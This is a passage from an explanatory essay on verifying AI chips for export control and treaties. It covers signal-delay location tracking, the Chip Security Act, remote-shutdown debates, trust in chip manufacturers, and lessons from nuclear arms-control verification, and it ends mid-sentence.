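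CSET compared signal delay with other ways of finding a chip, including GPS, inventory software, video inspections, physical inspections, and inspections in which the owner mails in the hardware. Only signal delay and physical inspection met all four of its criteria, which were verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay did. It recommends using signal delay to produce leads and having inspectors follow them up.

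The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so it cannot reliably tell neighboring data centers apart. Light covers 20 miles and back in about a fifth of a millisecond, so even a tiny network delay affects the result. That accuracy is often good enough for export control, where the question is usually whether a chip is in the right country.

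CSET concludes that a location verification system is affordable but that its cost is "non-trivial". Earlier estimates were lower. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), put the cost of a software-only version at less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. CSET's range is 39 to 500 servers, according to *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that is critical of the idea.

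Even the highest of these cost estimates is small compared with the smuggling trade that location checks would police. At the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues assumed, 450,000 smuggled chips would be worth $13.5 billion. The server estimates leave out the cost of inspectors to follow up leads, but money does not look like the main obstacle.

The chips would also need a way to sign their replies. R Street summarizes three options that CSET considered. Signing in software is the cheapest and least secure option, while signing in dedicated hardware is the most secure but does not help with chips that companies have already sold. CSET recommends a firmware update as a compromise, though some chips covered by export controls lack the necessary security features.

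Knowing a chip's location also reveals little about how it is used. A customer in one country can rent a chip in another over the internet, and signal delay does not show who that customer is. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might run cloud services for a US company or train models for an intermediary with ties to China. Voltgrid News also reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is allowed to be.

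CSET thinks these shortcomings have received too little attention, but still expects location checks to help enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. That standard is low but reasonable for export control. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the goal is to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings, since stopping all smuggling would be impossible.

A treaty verifier would get less from the same system. The party being verified is a state, the kind of adversary most able to falsify a chip's position. Accuracy of twenty miles is too coarse to show that a chip is still in its declared building, and a chip that the state never declared would not respond. Signal delay could still reveal that declared chips had left a region or stopped responding, which would help inspectors decide where to go.

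The parties would also have to agree on who runs the servers. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends a third party certified by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls. China would be unlikely to accept an operator certified by a US agency.

Some treaties might not require disclosing where the chips are. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive method in which neighboring systems keep checking that the others are present. The seller learns that the machines are still together without learning their location. Someone who wanted to divert one machine unnoticed would have to move the whole group. A rival worried about military targeting would reveal less this way than by sharing a map of its data centers, but the method could not show that the whole group had stayed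 in place.

### The Clipper chip

The US government tried to build its own access into security hardware long before AI chips. In 1993, it announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key so that investigators with legal authority could listen. It planned to split each key between two agencies so that neither could decrypt a call alone.

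In 1994, a paper by the cryptographer Matt Blaze, *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, showed that users could keep the Clipper chip's encryption while blocking investigators' access. Few people bought products with the chip, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

NVIDIA now uses Clipper as its main historical example. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that the chip created centralized weaknesses that adversaries could exploit and undermined users' confidence in their systems. The point about confidence is persuasive. The government had openly announced its access and customers still did not want it, so openness alone may not be enough to make people accept a control.

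Clipper is a weaker precedent for location checks. It gave the government a way to hear what people said, while a signal-delay check gives no access to the data on a chip. The closest parallel is Clipper's central store of keys, which would have been very valuable to a thief. A remote shutdown system would have a similar store, because someone would have to hold the keys that authorize a shutdown.

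### Tracking and shutdown become entangled

In May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic member of Congress and former physicist who has designed chips, described a plan for regulators to write rules for tracking chips after sale and for preventing unlicensed chips from starting, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Foster said the tracking technology was readily available and that NVIDIA had already built much of it into its chips. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

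The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsored, addressed the tracking half. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate that month, and eight members from both parties introduced it in the House on May 15. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) describes it as requiring chipmakers to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them. In its July AI Action Plan, the White House also told the government to explore location verification. Industry groups asked Congress to study the technical feasibility first.

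China objected almost immediately. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip the company designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) relays the regulator's claim that, according to US AI experts, NVIDIA's chips contained location tracking and could be shut down remotely.

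The regulator did not name the experts in that statement or offer technical evidence. Transformer suggests that the US tracking bill had fueled China's concerns, which is plausible given what Foster had said in May. But a chip with a built-in identity key can't be tracked until someone adds firmware that answers the signals and sets up the servers that send them. Foster's plan had presented tracking and shutdown together as one solution, and the regulator likewise did not separate them in its accusation.

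In its "No Backdoors" statement in August, NVIDIA said that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and called such features a gift to hackers and hostile actors. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Some people had suggested phones, which their owners can find or erase remotely, as a model for GPUs. NVIDIA replied that these phone features are optional software under the user's control.

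That distinction allowed for monitoring software. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, which was then optional. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are in authorized locations.

### The Chip Security Act in 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, up from 180 days in the original bill. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the customer's site, so tracking by signal delay would be only one option.

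Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, noted that periodic audits need not be random or at short notice, so a smuggler might have time to prepare. The law's flexibility suits companies, but some of the methods it permits may produce weak evidence.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, however, Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately agreed that they could implement the measures. They had put nothing in writing, but Foster described their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this".

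NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation, so the story depends on a sponsor of the bill, but other evidence makes it credible. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that NVIDIA had acknowledged that sending limited location and configuration data would be technically feasible. The article also quotes James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer who worked on the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, as saying that the necessary update would not take much work. The industry association's doubts may still apply to a worldwide system that has to withstand determined smugglers, which is harder to build than a feature that sends location data.

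NVIDIA then required some customers to use its own tool. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covered a report in early November that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to join a monitoring program to become official partners. On November 30, NVIDIA announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement for neoclouds outside the United States, but did not say when it would start, which chips it would cover, or what would happen to companies that refused.

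Congress was moving to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. China criticized the plan in July, and Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called it a new escalation in the rivalry between the two countries. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved attaching the act and two other chip bills. Leaders of both chambers had already agreed, and Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott's was the last approval needed.

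As of December 4, the final text had not been released. According to Faisal, the act directs the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Until the text appears, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether it keeps the choice of methods, the deadline or the limits on what the government may require.

### What the bill rules out

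The bill's supporters say that critics have confused tracking with shutdown. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit that backs the bill, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the bill requires mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. The clause's examples are kill switches and geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The nonprofit concludes that the bill forbids such features and is therefore consistent with NVIDIA's slogan.

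This goes further than the clause does. The quoted words prevent anyone from reading the bill as requiring a kill switch, but they do not stop a company from adding one or a later law from requiring one.

One supporter, the Center for AI Safety, also stresses that companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are, and says that owners of data centers cut off from the internet could choose on-site audits. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* makes a similar case and notes that the most promising method relies on attestation, which advanced chips already support. But the Commerce Department could still require additional mechanisms.

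According to Newsroom America, Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced GPUs, and the license would have to be verified before a chip could connect. An unlicensed chip would presumably be much less useful, so the bill would bring back the disabling half of the original plan. The Chip Security Act itself requires nothing beyond tracking, but overseas buyers have some reason to wonder whether tracking is a first step.

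### Whether built-in controls create a single point of failure

NVIDIA's technical argument is that built-in controls violate "defense in depth", the practice of layering protections so that no single flaw can bring down a system. Its statement mostly concerns controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. The argument is strong against secret access, because an owner cannot inspect, monitor or repair a feature that the manufacturer has hidden, and anyone else who discovers it gets the same access. A treaty verifier should not want a hidden feature either, because its discovery would discredit every other report from the chip.

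The backdoor objection is nearly as strong for remote shutdown, even when the owner has agreed to it. Consent makes the control legitimate, but the key can still be stolen. If one command can stop 100,000 chips, a thief who obtains the key or an official who sends the command by mistake can stop them all. NVIDIA lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic management among the uses of its GPUs. Limiting shutdown to large AI data centers would spare most of that equipment, but hospitals and governments also rent computing from data centers.

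The argument is much weaker when applied to open reporting. If a location server fails or someone steals its key, the chips continue to work. The regulator or treaty verifier may receive false information or none, which is a serious problem for them but doesn't shut down the owner's business. Reporting could also be one of several layers, alongside inspections and purchase records, as CSET recommends.

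R Street argues that even open reporting would weaken security. It says that adding a communication path to the secure enclave would defeat the enclave's purpose, which is to isolate sensitive work. It also warns that attackers could disrupt the landmark servers or interfere with signal timing, and that the servers would have a network connection to every tracked chip.

R Street overstates the first objection. Attestation already sends signed messages from the chip to checkers elsewhere, and confidential computing depends on those messages. A location check would send a similar message and time it. Any new code can contain flaws, though, so the objection is worth testing before millions of chips receive an update. The added risk depends on how much new code the update contains, whether that code can reach anything besides the signing function, and whether outsiders can examine it. The landmark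 servers are a more serious concern because they would hold a record of where the world's AI chips are.

NVIDIA's conduct supports the distinction between reporting and shutdown. The company still rejects kill switches, but it now requires some customers to report the location of their chips for US audits. Fleet Intelligence is open source, so customers can examine it, and NVIDIA describes it openly. In these respects it resembles the "open, transparent software" that the company defended in 2025.

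The tool is no longer optional for everyone, however. A neocloud that needs NVIDIA's chips has few alternatives, so it is not entirely free to refuse. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies GPU servers in Malaysia, as saying that if promising to use the tool helped customers get approval for GPUs, "by all means, we're going to do it". Schoen had worried about the same kind of pressure on PC owners two decades earlier. A state negotiating a treaty has more bargaining power than a Malaysian cloud company, especially if its rival's chips also have to report.

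### Dividing the power to stop chips

Some researchers would accept remote shutdown if no single government controlled it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, described such a system in his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*. He wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if AI became dangerous, to give people time to prepare. He preferred to start with legal liability and offered this cut as a stronger option if liability was not enough.

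Each industrial-scale AI machine would contain a trusted chip that let it keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Consumer hardware would be exempt, partly to avoid putting kill switches in people's laptops.

The signatures would not be tied to particular devices, so the same three would work for every machine. The signing bodies therefore could not quietly cut off one country or company while letting the others continue. Buterin suggested that machines could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, which would prevent the bodies from sending them secretly to favored users.

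The rule divides the power to keep machines running, but it does not divide the power to stop them. All three bodies have to sign, so any one of them can cause a shutdown by refusing. In general, if machines need signatures from *k* of *n* bodies, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to stop them:

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the machines | Stolen keys that would keep them running |
|---|---|---|
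| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

Requiring all three signatures makes a pause easy to start and hard to evade, which suits Buterin's purpose. A thief could not keep banned machines running with a single stolen key. But a cyberattack, a strike or a political dispute at any one of the three bodies could halt legitimate AI data centers worldwide within a week, so NVIDIA's objection still applies in a modified form. A looser rule tolerates such accidents better but makes a pause harder to achieve.

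A system could also leave chips running until several parties jointly ordered them to stop. This would protect owners from a single hostile or careless party, but the order would have to reach the chips, and an owner who wanted to keep running them would have a strong incentive to block it. Enforcement proposals therefore often make permission to run expire, and owners worry most about this expiry.

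*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a broader version, in which chips would automatically enforce rules that states had agreed on, and states could change the rules through signed updates. It contrasts this with agreements in which the hardware only supplies evidence of compliance. Automatic enforcement would stop a violation as it happened, whereas an inspector might discover it months later. But the states would have to agree on the exact rule in advance, and a badly written rule would also block lawful work.

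### The sovereignty objection

Even if the keys are divided, a state could still object that outsiders would decide whether its computers run. Clipper also divided its keys, but between two US government agencies, so the division offered little reassurance to a foreign buyer. International bodies would be more neutral, but someone would still have to choose them, and powerful states might dominate them. A state without influence over any of the three would have no say in whether its own computers run.

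Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures would partly address this problem by preventing the bodies from singling out one country. But the system could not be used to punish a single violator, because the other states could stop its machines only by stopping their own. A shutdown would also do more harm to states whose economies or armed forces relied heavily on AI.

A state could also prefer hardware without the control. Transformer reports a concern that tracking requirements alone might push foreign buyers toward Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, even though their chips are less advanced. A shutdown mechanism would give buyers a stronger reason to switch. A global pause would therefore need the cooperation of every country that makes advanced chips. China is expanding its own production, and it summoned the manufacturer over the mere suspicion of remote shutdown.

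States have accepted intrusive reporting in arms control agreements, including inspections and exchanges of data about their nuclear forces, but those agreements did not let a rival switch off the weapons. A state that concluded the other side was cheating could withdraw and still have its arsenal. Reporting on AI chips would likewise let a state withdraw and keep using its chips, which makes reporting much easier to negotiate than remote shutdown. However, it would leave enforcement to diplomacy, sanctions and the threat that the other side would withdraw as well.

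## Trust in the manufacturer

A signed report from a chip is only as reliable as the companies that made the chip. If one of them hid a backdoor in the circuits or kept a copy of the keys, then secure boot, attestation, enclaves and location checks could all give the expected results and still be wrong. Defenders deal with this by buying from suppliers they trust, but two rival states may have no supplier that both trust.

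### What a supplier controls

Making a chip involves several jobs, and each gives whoever does it some power over the later checks:

| Job | What the supplier controls | What everyone else has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chip | The circuits and the permanent start-up code | The design has no hidden functions |
| Manufacturing and packaging | The physical chip | The chip matches the design |
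| Installing keys | The chip's identity key and certificate | Nobody kept a copy of the key or certified a false device |
| Signing updates | The firmware that the chip accepts | Every signed version is honest |

NVIDIA designed the H100, certifies its identity key, signs its firmware and publishes the hashes that a verifier should expect. Good design can reduce how much users have to trust a supplier. Apple's newer chips, for example, generate their own secret keys, but the phone's owner still has to trust that the circuit works as Apple describes.

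A state that distrusted the factory would have few alternatives. Ansari notes that, as of 2023, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominated production of the most advanced chips, and its only competitors were Samsung and Intel.

### Why rivals cannot just pick a trusted supplier

Nuclear inspectors also worry about who makes their equipment. *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, a Sandia paper by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, examines how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could protect its monitoring devices from cyberattack. It describes risks at each stage of a device's life, from the first list of requirements to retirement. Its first recommendations for the design and manufacturing stages are to use a trusted designer and a trusted manufacturer.

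That works for an organization buying for itself, but treaty equipment has to satisfy two parties. The IAEA partly addresses this by having an independent group look for vulnerabilities, through a different member state's support program from the one that developed the device. Haddal and colleagues recommend another review after any modification. They also warn that approval can take several years, so a device may lack up-to-date protection by the time inspectors use it. Such delays would be a bigger problem for AI chips, since NVIDIA went from Hopper to Blackwell to Rubin in about four years.

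Baker and colleagues plan for the possibility that a government directs the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user to work together against the verifier. Several of the security experts they interviewed said that this threat differs from the ones they usually plan for. An ordinary customer who doubts one of these companies can often rely on another.

Hardware security researchers often treat the factory or assembly company as untrustworthy, but less often the designer. A dishonest designer could misuse its authority to sign updates. It could also publish false performance figures, which would make compute accounting unreliable. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the figures roughly by comparing new chips with known ones. They also mention the US Defense Department's Trusted Foundry Program as a possible source of trustworthy manufacturing, but a Pentagon-approved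 factory would do little to reassure China.

Ansari argues that compromise during production is a more serious state-level threat than physical attacks on finished chips. An attacker has to open finished chips one at a time, whereas a backdoor added during design, manufacturing or packaging could affect an entire production run. Tamper-evident packaging would not reveal the backdoor, because it would already be in the chip when the chip was sealed.

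If every chip in a production run has a backdoor, inspectors might need to examine only a few chips, far fewer than the number of warheads they would have to check to find one diverted from a stock of 1,550. The difficulty is recognizing the backdoor. Until someone can convincingly rule one out, suspicion alone can damage a supplier, as NVIDIA found when China accused it without offering technical evidence.

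### Authentication and certification

Arms-control engineers faced the same problem with equipment for measuring nuclear warheads. An inspector needs to confirm that a container holds what the host declared, but detailed measurements could reveal how the host builds its weapons. The equipment therefore has an information barrier, which keeps the measurements inside and releases only an agreed result, such as whether the amount of a material is above a threshold.

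Both sides then need to check the equipment. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, distinguish two processes:

- In authentication, the inspector gains confidence that the equipment accurately reports the true state of the item.
- In certification, the host makes sure that the equipment will not reveal sensitive information.

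Each side typically wants to be the last to have access to the equipment. If the host certifies it and then the inspector examines it alone, the host can no longer be sure it is the same equipment. Reversing the order gives the inspector the same worry.

Apart from this, the two sides want much the same design. MacArthur and colleagues list 14 principles, 10 of which serve both authentication and certification, such as simplicity, minimal functions and fully inspectable parts. The host also wants equipment that contains no secrets when switched off and releases none if it fails. The inspector, who cannot guard a device inside the host's building, cares more about tamper evidence and protection from unauthorized access.

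Neither side should accept a "black box", a component that only the other side fully understands. This rule is hard to apply to an H100, which has 80 billion transistors and few published specifications.

### Choosing among identical copies

MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure that gives the host the last private access to the equipment and lets the inspector check it indirectly:

1. Both sides design the equipment together and collaborate as much as possible on building and testing it.
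2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspector chooses one copy at random for the inspection and one or more to take home. Any others go into storage under both sides' seals.
4. In its own laboratory, the inspector can subject the copies it took home to any test, including a comparison with the agreed design.
5. Both sides test the copy chosen for the inspection to confirm that it works.
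6. They use that copy for the inspection.

The host is confident because it certified every copy, and the inspector is confident because the host could not know which copy would be used and which would go to a foreign laboratory.

A simple calculation shows how strong this protection is. Suppose that the host has secretly altered *k* of *n* copies and the inspector takes *m* home. The host gets away with it only if the copy in use is an altered one and all the copies taken home are honest. The probability of that is:

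$$P = \frac{k}{n} \times \frac{\binom{n-k}{m}}{\binom{n-1}{m}}$$

The first fraction is the chance that the inspector uses an altered copy. The second is the chance that, if so, every copy taken home is unaltered. If the host has altered five of ten copies, the host succeeds 28 percent of the time when the inspector takes one home and 6 percent of the time when the inspector takes three. If the host has altered only one, it succeeds 10 percent of the time however many the inspector takes home, because there is no other altered copy to find. Preparing more copies would lower this 10 percent chance but cost more.

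The calculation assumes that laboratory tests always detect an alteration and that nobody changes the chosen copy afterward. MacArthur and colleagues say that the host has to keep custody of the equipment from certification until the inspection, while the inspector has to monitor the chosen copy inside the host's building and protect the copies in transit home. They warn that this can become cumbersome and expensive, and that the practicalities of random selection "are not well understood". By 2012, engineers had only partly demonstrated joint development. The procedure also assumes that both states are committed to the agreement, a more optimistic assumption than that of Baker and colleagues, who plan for determined cheating.

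Random selection suits AI chips fairly well, because factories make them in large, nearly identical batches. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors examine a random sample. Joint development is harder to apply to AI chips, because companies have already designed them for their own customers and two governments are unlikely to redesign them together. The governments could more realistically develop a small monitoring device together.

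### Hardware from one side, firmware from the other

*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer proposal from Sandia, in which a "red" side processes the secret measurements and a "black" side communicates with people. The host supplies the red hardware, and the inspector supplies the firmware that runs on it. The host and the inspector each have their own black side, which receives the non-sensitive result.

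Because the host builds the only hardware that handles its secrets, it can make sure that the hardware has no hidden transmitter. The inspector writes the program that turns measurements into a result, so it knows what the calculation should be. Because each party has its own black side, neither has to rely on a display the other built.

The inspector still has to trust that the host's hardware runs the firmware faithfully, and the host has to examine a rival's code before letting it process secret data. Brotz and colleagues present the approach as a new design concept, so it is much less mature than the equipment inspectors already use.

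On-chip verification of AI would divide the work in a similar way, with the prover's hardware running system software that the verifier accepts. Normally, though, the chip's vendor decides which system software it runs. Baker and colleagues suggest that states that distrust the vendor could revoke its signing key and give a chosen verifier the authority to approve system software. Revocation is already a common function, and it can also keep a stolen key from being a permanent weakness. But the prover would then depend on a rival to approve its software, including urgent security updates.

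Nuclear verification offers a precedent for sharing keys. The US National Nuclear Security Administration describes an early measurement system called CIVET in its joint report with Britain on the two countries' technical cooperation from 2000 to 2015. CIVET's designers assumed that encryption with two keys would prevent either side from reading or changing the stored reference data, and that both sides' keys would be used to check the software while it ran. This arrangement protects each side from the other, but either can delay the work by withholding its key.

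### What allied inspectors and hosts learned

The United States and Britain tested some of these ideas in exercises at working nuclear weapons sites, and several of the difficulties came more from people than from equipment. In 2002, American visitors played a foreign delegation at Burghfield, where Britain assembles and dismantles warheads. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration, minor issues at first escalated into disagreement and mistrust, and the teams began to compromise only gradually. The site let well-prepared staff answer questions in person, and they revealed no sensitive information despite some searching questions.

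The American site, Pantex, was more cautious in 2006 and scripted its answers in advance. That made leaks less likely, but the British visitors initially wondered whether the people they were talking to really worked there. They became more confident as they received more information.

The most elaborate exercise ended in 2011 with the dismantling of a realistic mock warhead containing real nuclear material. The Americans played a country called Tachonia and the British played one called Avalonia (Hauck and Russell, 2016, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*). The two countries first negotiated which equipment to use and then agreed on detailed procedures for using it.

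Authentication caused friction between the inspectors and the hosts. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, which quotes the review, the inspectors did not expect to have to justify their tests or their reasons for rejecting equipment. The hosts expected an equal say, partly because a badly conducted test could make a compliant country appear to be cheating. The inspectors found the hosts' questions "intrusive and controlling". When the inspectors refused to answer, the hosts began to doubt that they sincerely wanted to cooperate.

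The United States and the United Kingdom were close allies with a 1958 agreement that let them share nuclear secrets, so a failed information barrier would not have caused an illegal leak. The United States and China would start with much less trust, so they would be wise to settle in advance who may attend a test and what reasons an inspector must give for rejecting a device.

The exercises increased support for joint development. In 2013, the two countries began jointly designing a portal monitor, a device that detects small amounts of nuclear material passing through a doorway, partly to test how to authenticate and certify the same equipment. The National Nuclear Security Administration explains that joint designers can include features for both purposes from the start, whereas a system designed only for certification is hard to authenticate later.

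### Publishing the design

For AI hardware, the closest equivalent to a joint design is an open one, which anyone can examine. Two open-source hardware roots of trust have made considerable progress. OpenTitan is a design for a security chip, and Caliptra is a block that chip designers can build into a larger processor.

Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that OpenTitan was in Chromebooks on sale to the public. OpenTitan had entered production 13 months earlier at the chip company Nuvoton, and Google expected to start using it in its data centers later in 2026. More than 275 people have contributed to the code, and the project runs over 40,000 tests every night. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC also tested the finished chip in cooperation with the design teams, and its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of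 Trust (RoT)* reports that this led to several improvements in the chip's defenses.

An open design lets each side look for hidden functions without relying on the designer's word. It also reduces dependence on a single supplier because, according to Google, users can buy the chip or manufacture it themselves. Two states could therefore agree on a design without having to agree on who makes it.

One of OpenTitan's commercial advantages could be a drawback in a treaty. Google says that owners can take control of the chip, which helps them set their own update schedule without relying on another party's signature. A defender has good reason to want that freedom, but under a treaty the owner is the prover, and a verifier could not accept a chip whose owner alone decided what it ran. The parties would have to use the same open hardware with different rules about keys.

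Caliptra, which handles functions such as secure boot and attestation, is closer to the AI chip itself. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), the project is for data-center devices, including GPUs, and publishes both its hardware design and its firmware. In the Microsoft post *Caliptra 2.1*, Bryankel (2025) explains that the first version covered identity and measurement, while version 2.1 is a complete root-of-trust subsystem with stronger key management. Outside reviews of the design include NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023), which Microsoft commissioned for an early version.

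Adoption of Caliptra seems to be growing. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* reports that cloud companies increasingly build it into their hardware. Work on the next version continues, and a CHIPS Alliance conference program (2026) listed an October talk on better testing for Caliptra 2.2. NVIDIA's role as a founder does not show that its current AI chips contain Caliptra.

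Anyone can use Caliptra or contribute to it, but its four founding companies, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. All four are American, so a Chinese verifier could read the entire design and still object to who controls changes to it.

OpenTitan and Caliptra leave most of an AI chip closed. Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy, so a verifier would have to confirm that it was really connected to the rest of the chip. A harmless root of trust also does not rule out a backdoor elsewhere in a proprietary processor. Petrie and colleagues still recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra for the separate checking processor in their flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. In that design, the verifier would need to know less about the AI chip itself.

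Chip companies could publish more of their designs, but these are valuable trade secrets. Baker and colleagues argue that companies might lose less than expected by publishing, because it could increase customers' confidence and thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the leading designs. A company could instead reveal its design only to a checking program inside an enclave. But the verifier would need another reason to trust the enclave's hardware, so this method cannot establish the initial trust.

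### Comparing the chip with the design

An open design is useful only if the chip in the machine follows it. Baker and colleagues outline how inspectors could check this on a random sample:

1. They remove the chip's layers one by one and scan each with an electron microscope.
2. They compare the scans with the published layout, the map of where every component should be.
3. They work out which circuits the layout forms and compare these with the published circuit design.

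Semiconductor companies already do versions of this to investigate faulty chips and support patent disputes. If the sampled chips matched the published design, that would show that the factory had added nothing to them, but the design itself would still need to be checked for backdoors. Mathematical proofs can help with that check, but they take a lot of labor for complex hardware. Baker and colleagues think that progress in AI could reduce that labor.

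Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, with features only nanometers wide, so scanning one could take too long for an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest working on many identical chips at once, each taken apart to a different layer. At the extreme, a single complete scan of a 100-layer chip would destroy 100 chips, worth $3 million at the H100 price they assumed. Inspectors could save time and money by scanning only the security module, but they would learn little about the rest of the chip.

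Sampling can also miss rare alterations. If a supplier had altered one chip in a thousand, a sample of 50 would include an altered chip only about 5 percent of the time. Scanning is therefore much better at detecting a backdoor throughout a production run, which is Ansari's main worry, than at detecting a few special chips made for a particular data center. Scanning also cannot show whether someone kept a copy of a key, because copying a key leaves the chip unchanged.

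The necessary microscopes exist, but there is not yet a complete method for checking a chip against its design. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed the comparison of a scanned layout with its design as an open research challenge. They wrote that most of the specific problems on their list had received little or no work, because so few people need protection from a chip's designer, manufacturer and user at the same time.

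### Openness as a defense

Vitalik Buterin, who proposed the three-signature system for pausing AI, argues that many more people need this kind of protection. His *The Importance of Full-Stack Openness and Verifiability* is mainly about everyday technology, such as health trackers, voting systems, payment devices and public cameras. He points out that closed technology can be very safe, as commercial aircraft show, but it cannot earn the trust of people who distrust each other. An election, for example, needs a count that is accurate and that the losing side accepts.

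The same distinction applies to a treaty, because a proprietary chip's reports could all be accurate and still not prove compliance to a rival government that has no way to confirm them. Buterin also argues that dependence on a closed supplier gives the supplier's country leverage, even if the product is secure. He therefore sees open and verifiable hardware as a defense against both intruders and powerful suppliers. For example, a public camera could provide proof that it released only limited information, and members of the public could take randomly chosen cameras apart to check.

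Buterin suggests that auditors place random orders for chips while posing as ordinary customers, then take the chips apart. This would make it hard for a supplier to send them specially prepared samples. Infrared or X-ray scanning could eventually check chips without destroying them, which might allow auditors to scan every chip instead of a sample. But Buterin acknowledges that today's X-ray machines are not accessible enough for the public to use this way. Many chip design tools are also closed, which makes it harder to know what a correct chip should look like.

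Until better scanners are available, a simpler check could use a physical unclonable function (PUF) to link each device to a batch that experts had examined. A PUF is a circuit that derives a repeatable secret from tiny manufacturing differences, so no copy gives the same answers. A phone could use it to confirm that a device came from a known manufacturer's batch and that an independent party had thoroughly checked a random sample of that batch. Ansari cites a warning that the security and feasibility of using PUFs to identify chips still need research.

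Buterin's standard is in one respect harder to meet than a treaty's, because he wants ordinary people to be able to check their own devices. A treaty needs only a few governments to be able to check the hardware, and they can afford laboratories that the public cannot. But those governments would have to examine some of the most complex chips in the world, while Buterin's near-term goals are secure personal devices and simple public equipment such as smart locks. Sales of these products could fund open design tools and better scanners before anyone has to use them on an AI chip.

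## One shared device or two separate ones

Even if two states found hardware that both could trust, they would have to decide whether to use one shared device or separate ones. A single device could protect its owner from intruders and also report to the verifier. Alternatively, the owner could keep its own security hardware, and the states could install separate equipment for the treaty. Nuclear inspectors face a similar choice, because the plants they inspect already contain instruments that measure much of what they need to know.

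### Joint-use equipment in nuclear plants

Joint-use equipment is monitoring equipment that a nuclear plant's operator and its inspectors both rely on. The main reason to share it is to save money. In a 2019 Sandia presentation, *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards*, Finch, Hamel and colleagues explain that the IAEA had more facilities to inspect without a matching increase in its budget. Operators of large, automated plants often use instruments similar to the ones inspectors need. Sharing them spreads the cost, makes data easier to collect and reduces inspectors' exposure to radiation. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement also requires the agency to "avoid unnecessary duplication" of a state's own accounting system.

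In return, the operator loses much of its control over the equipment. Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008), in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*, describe the terms:

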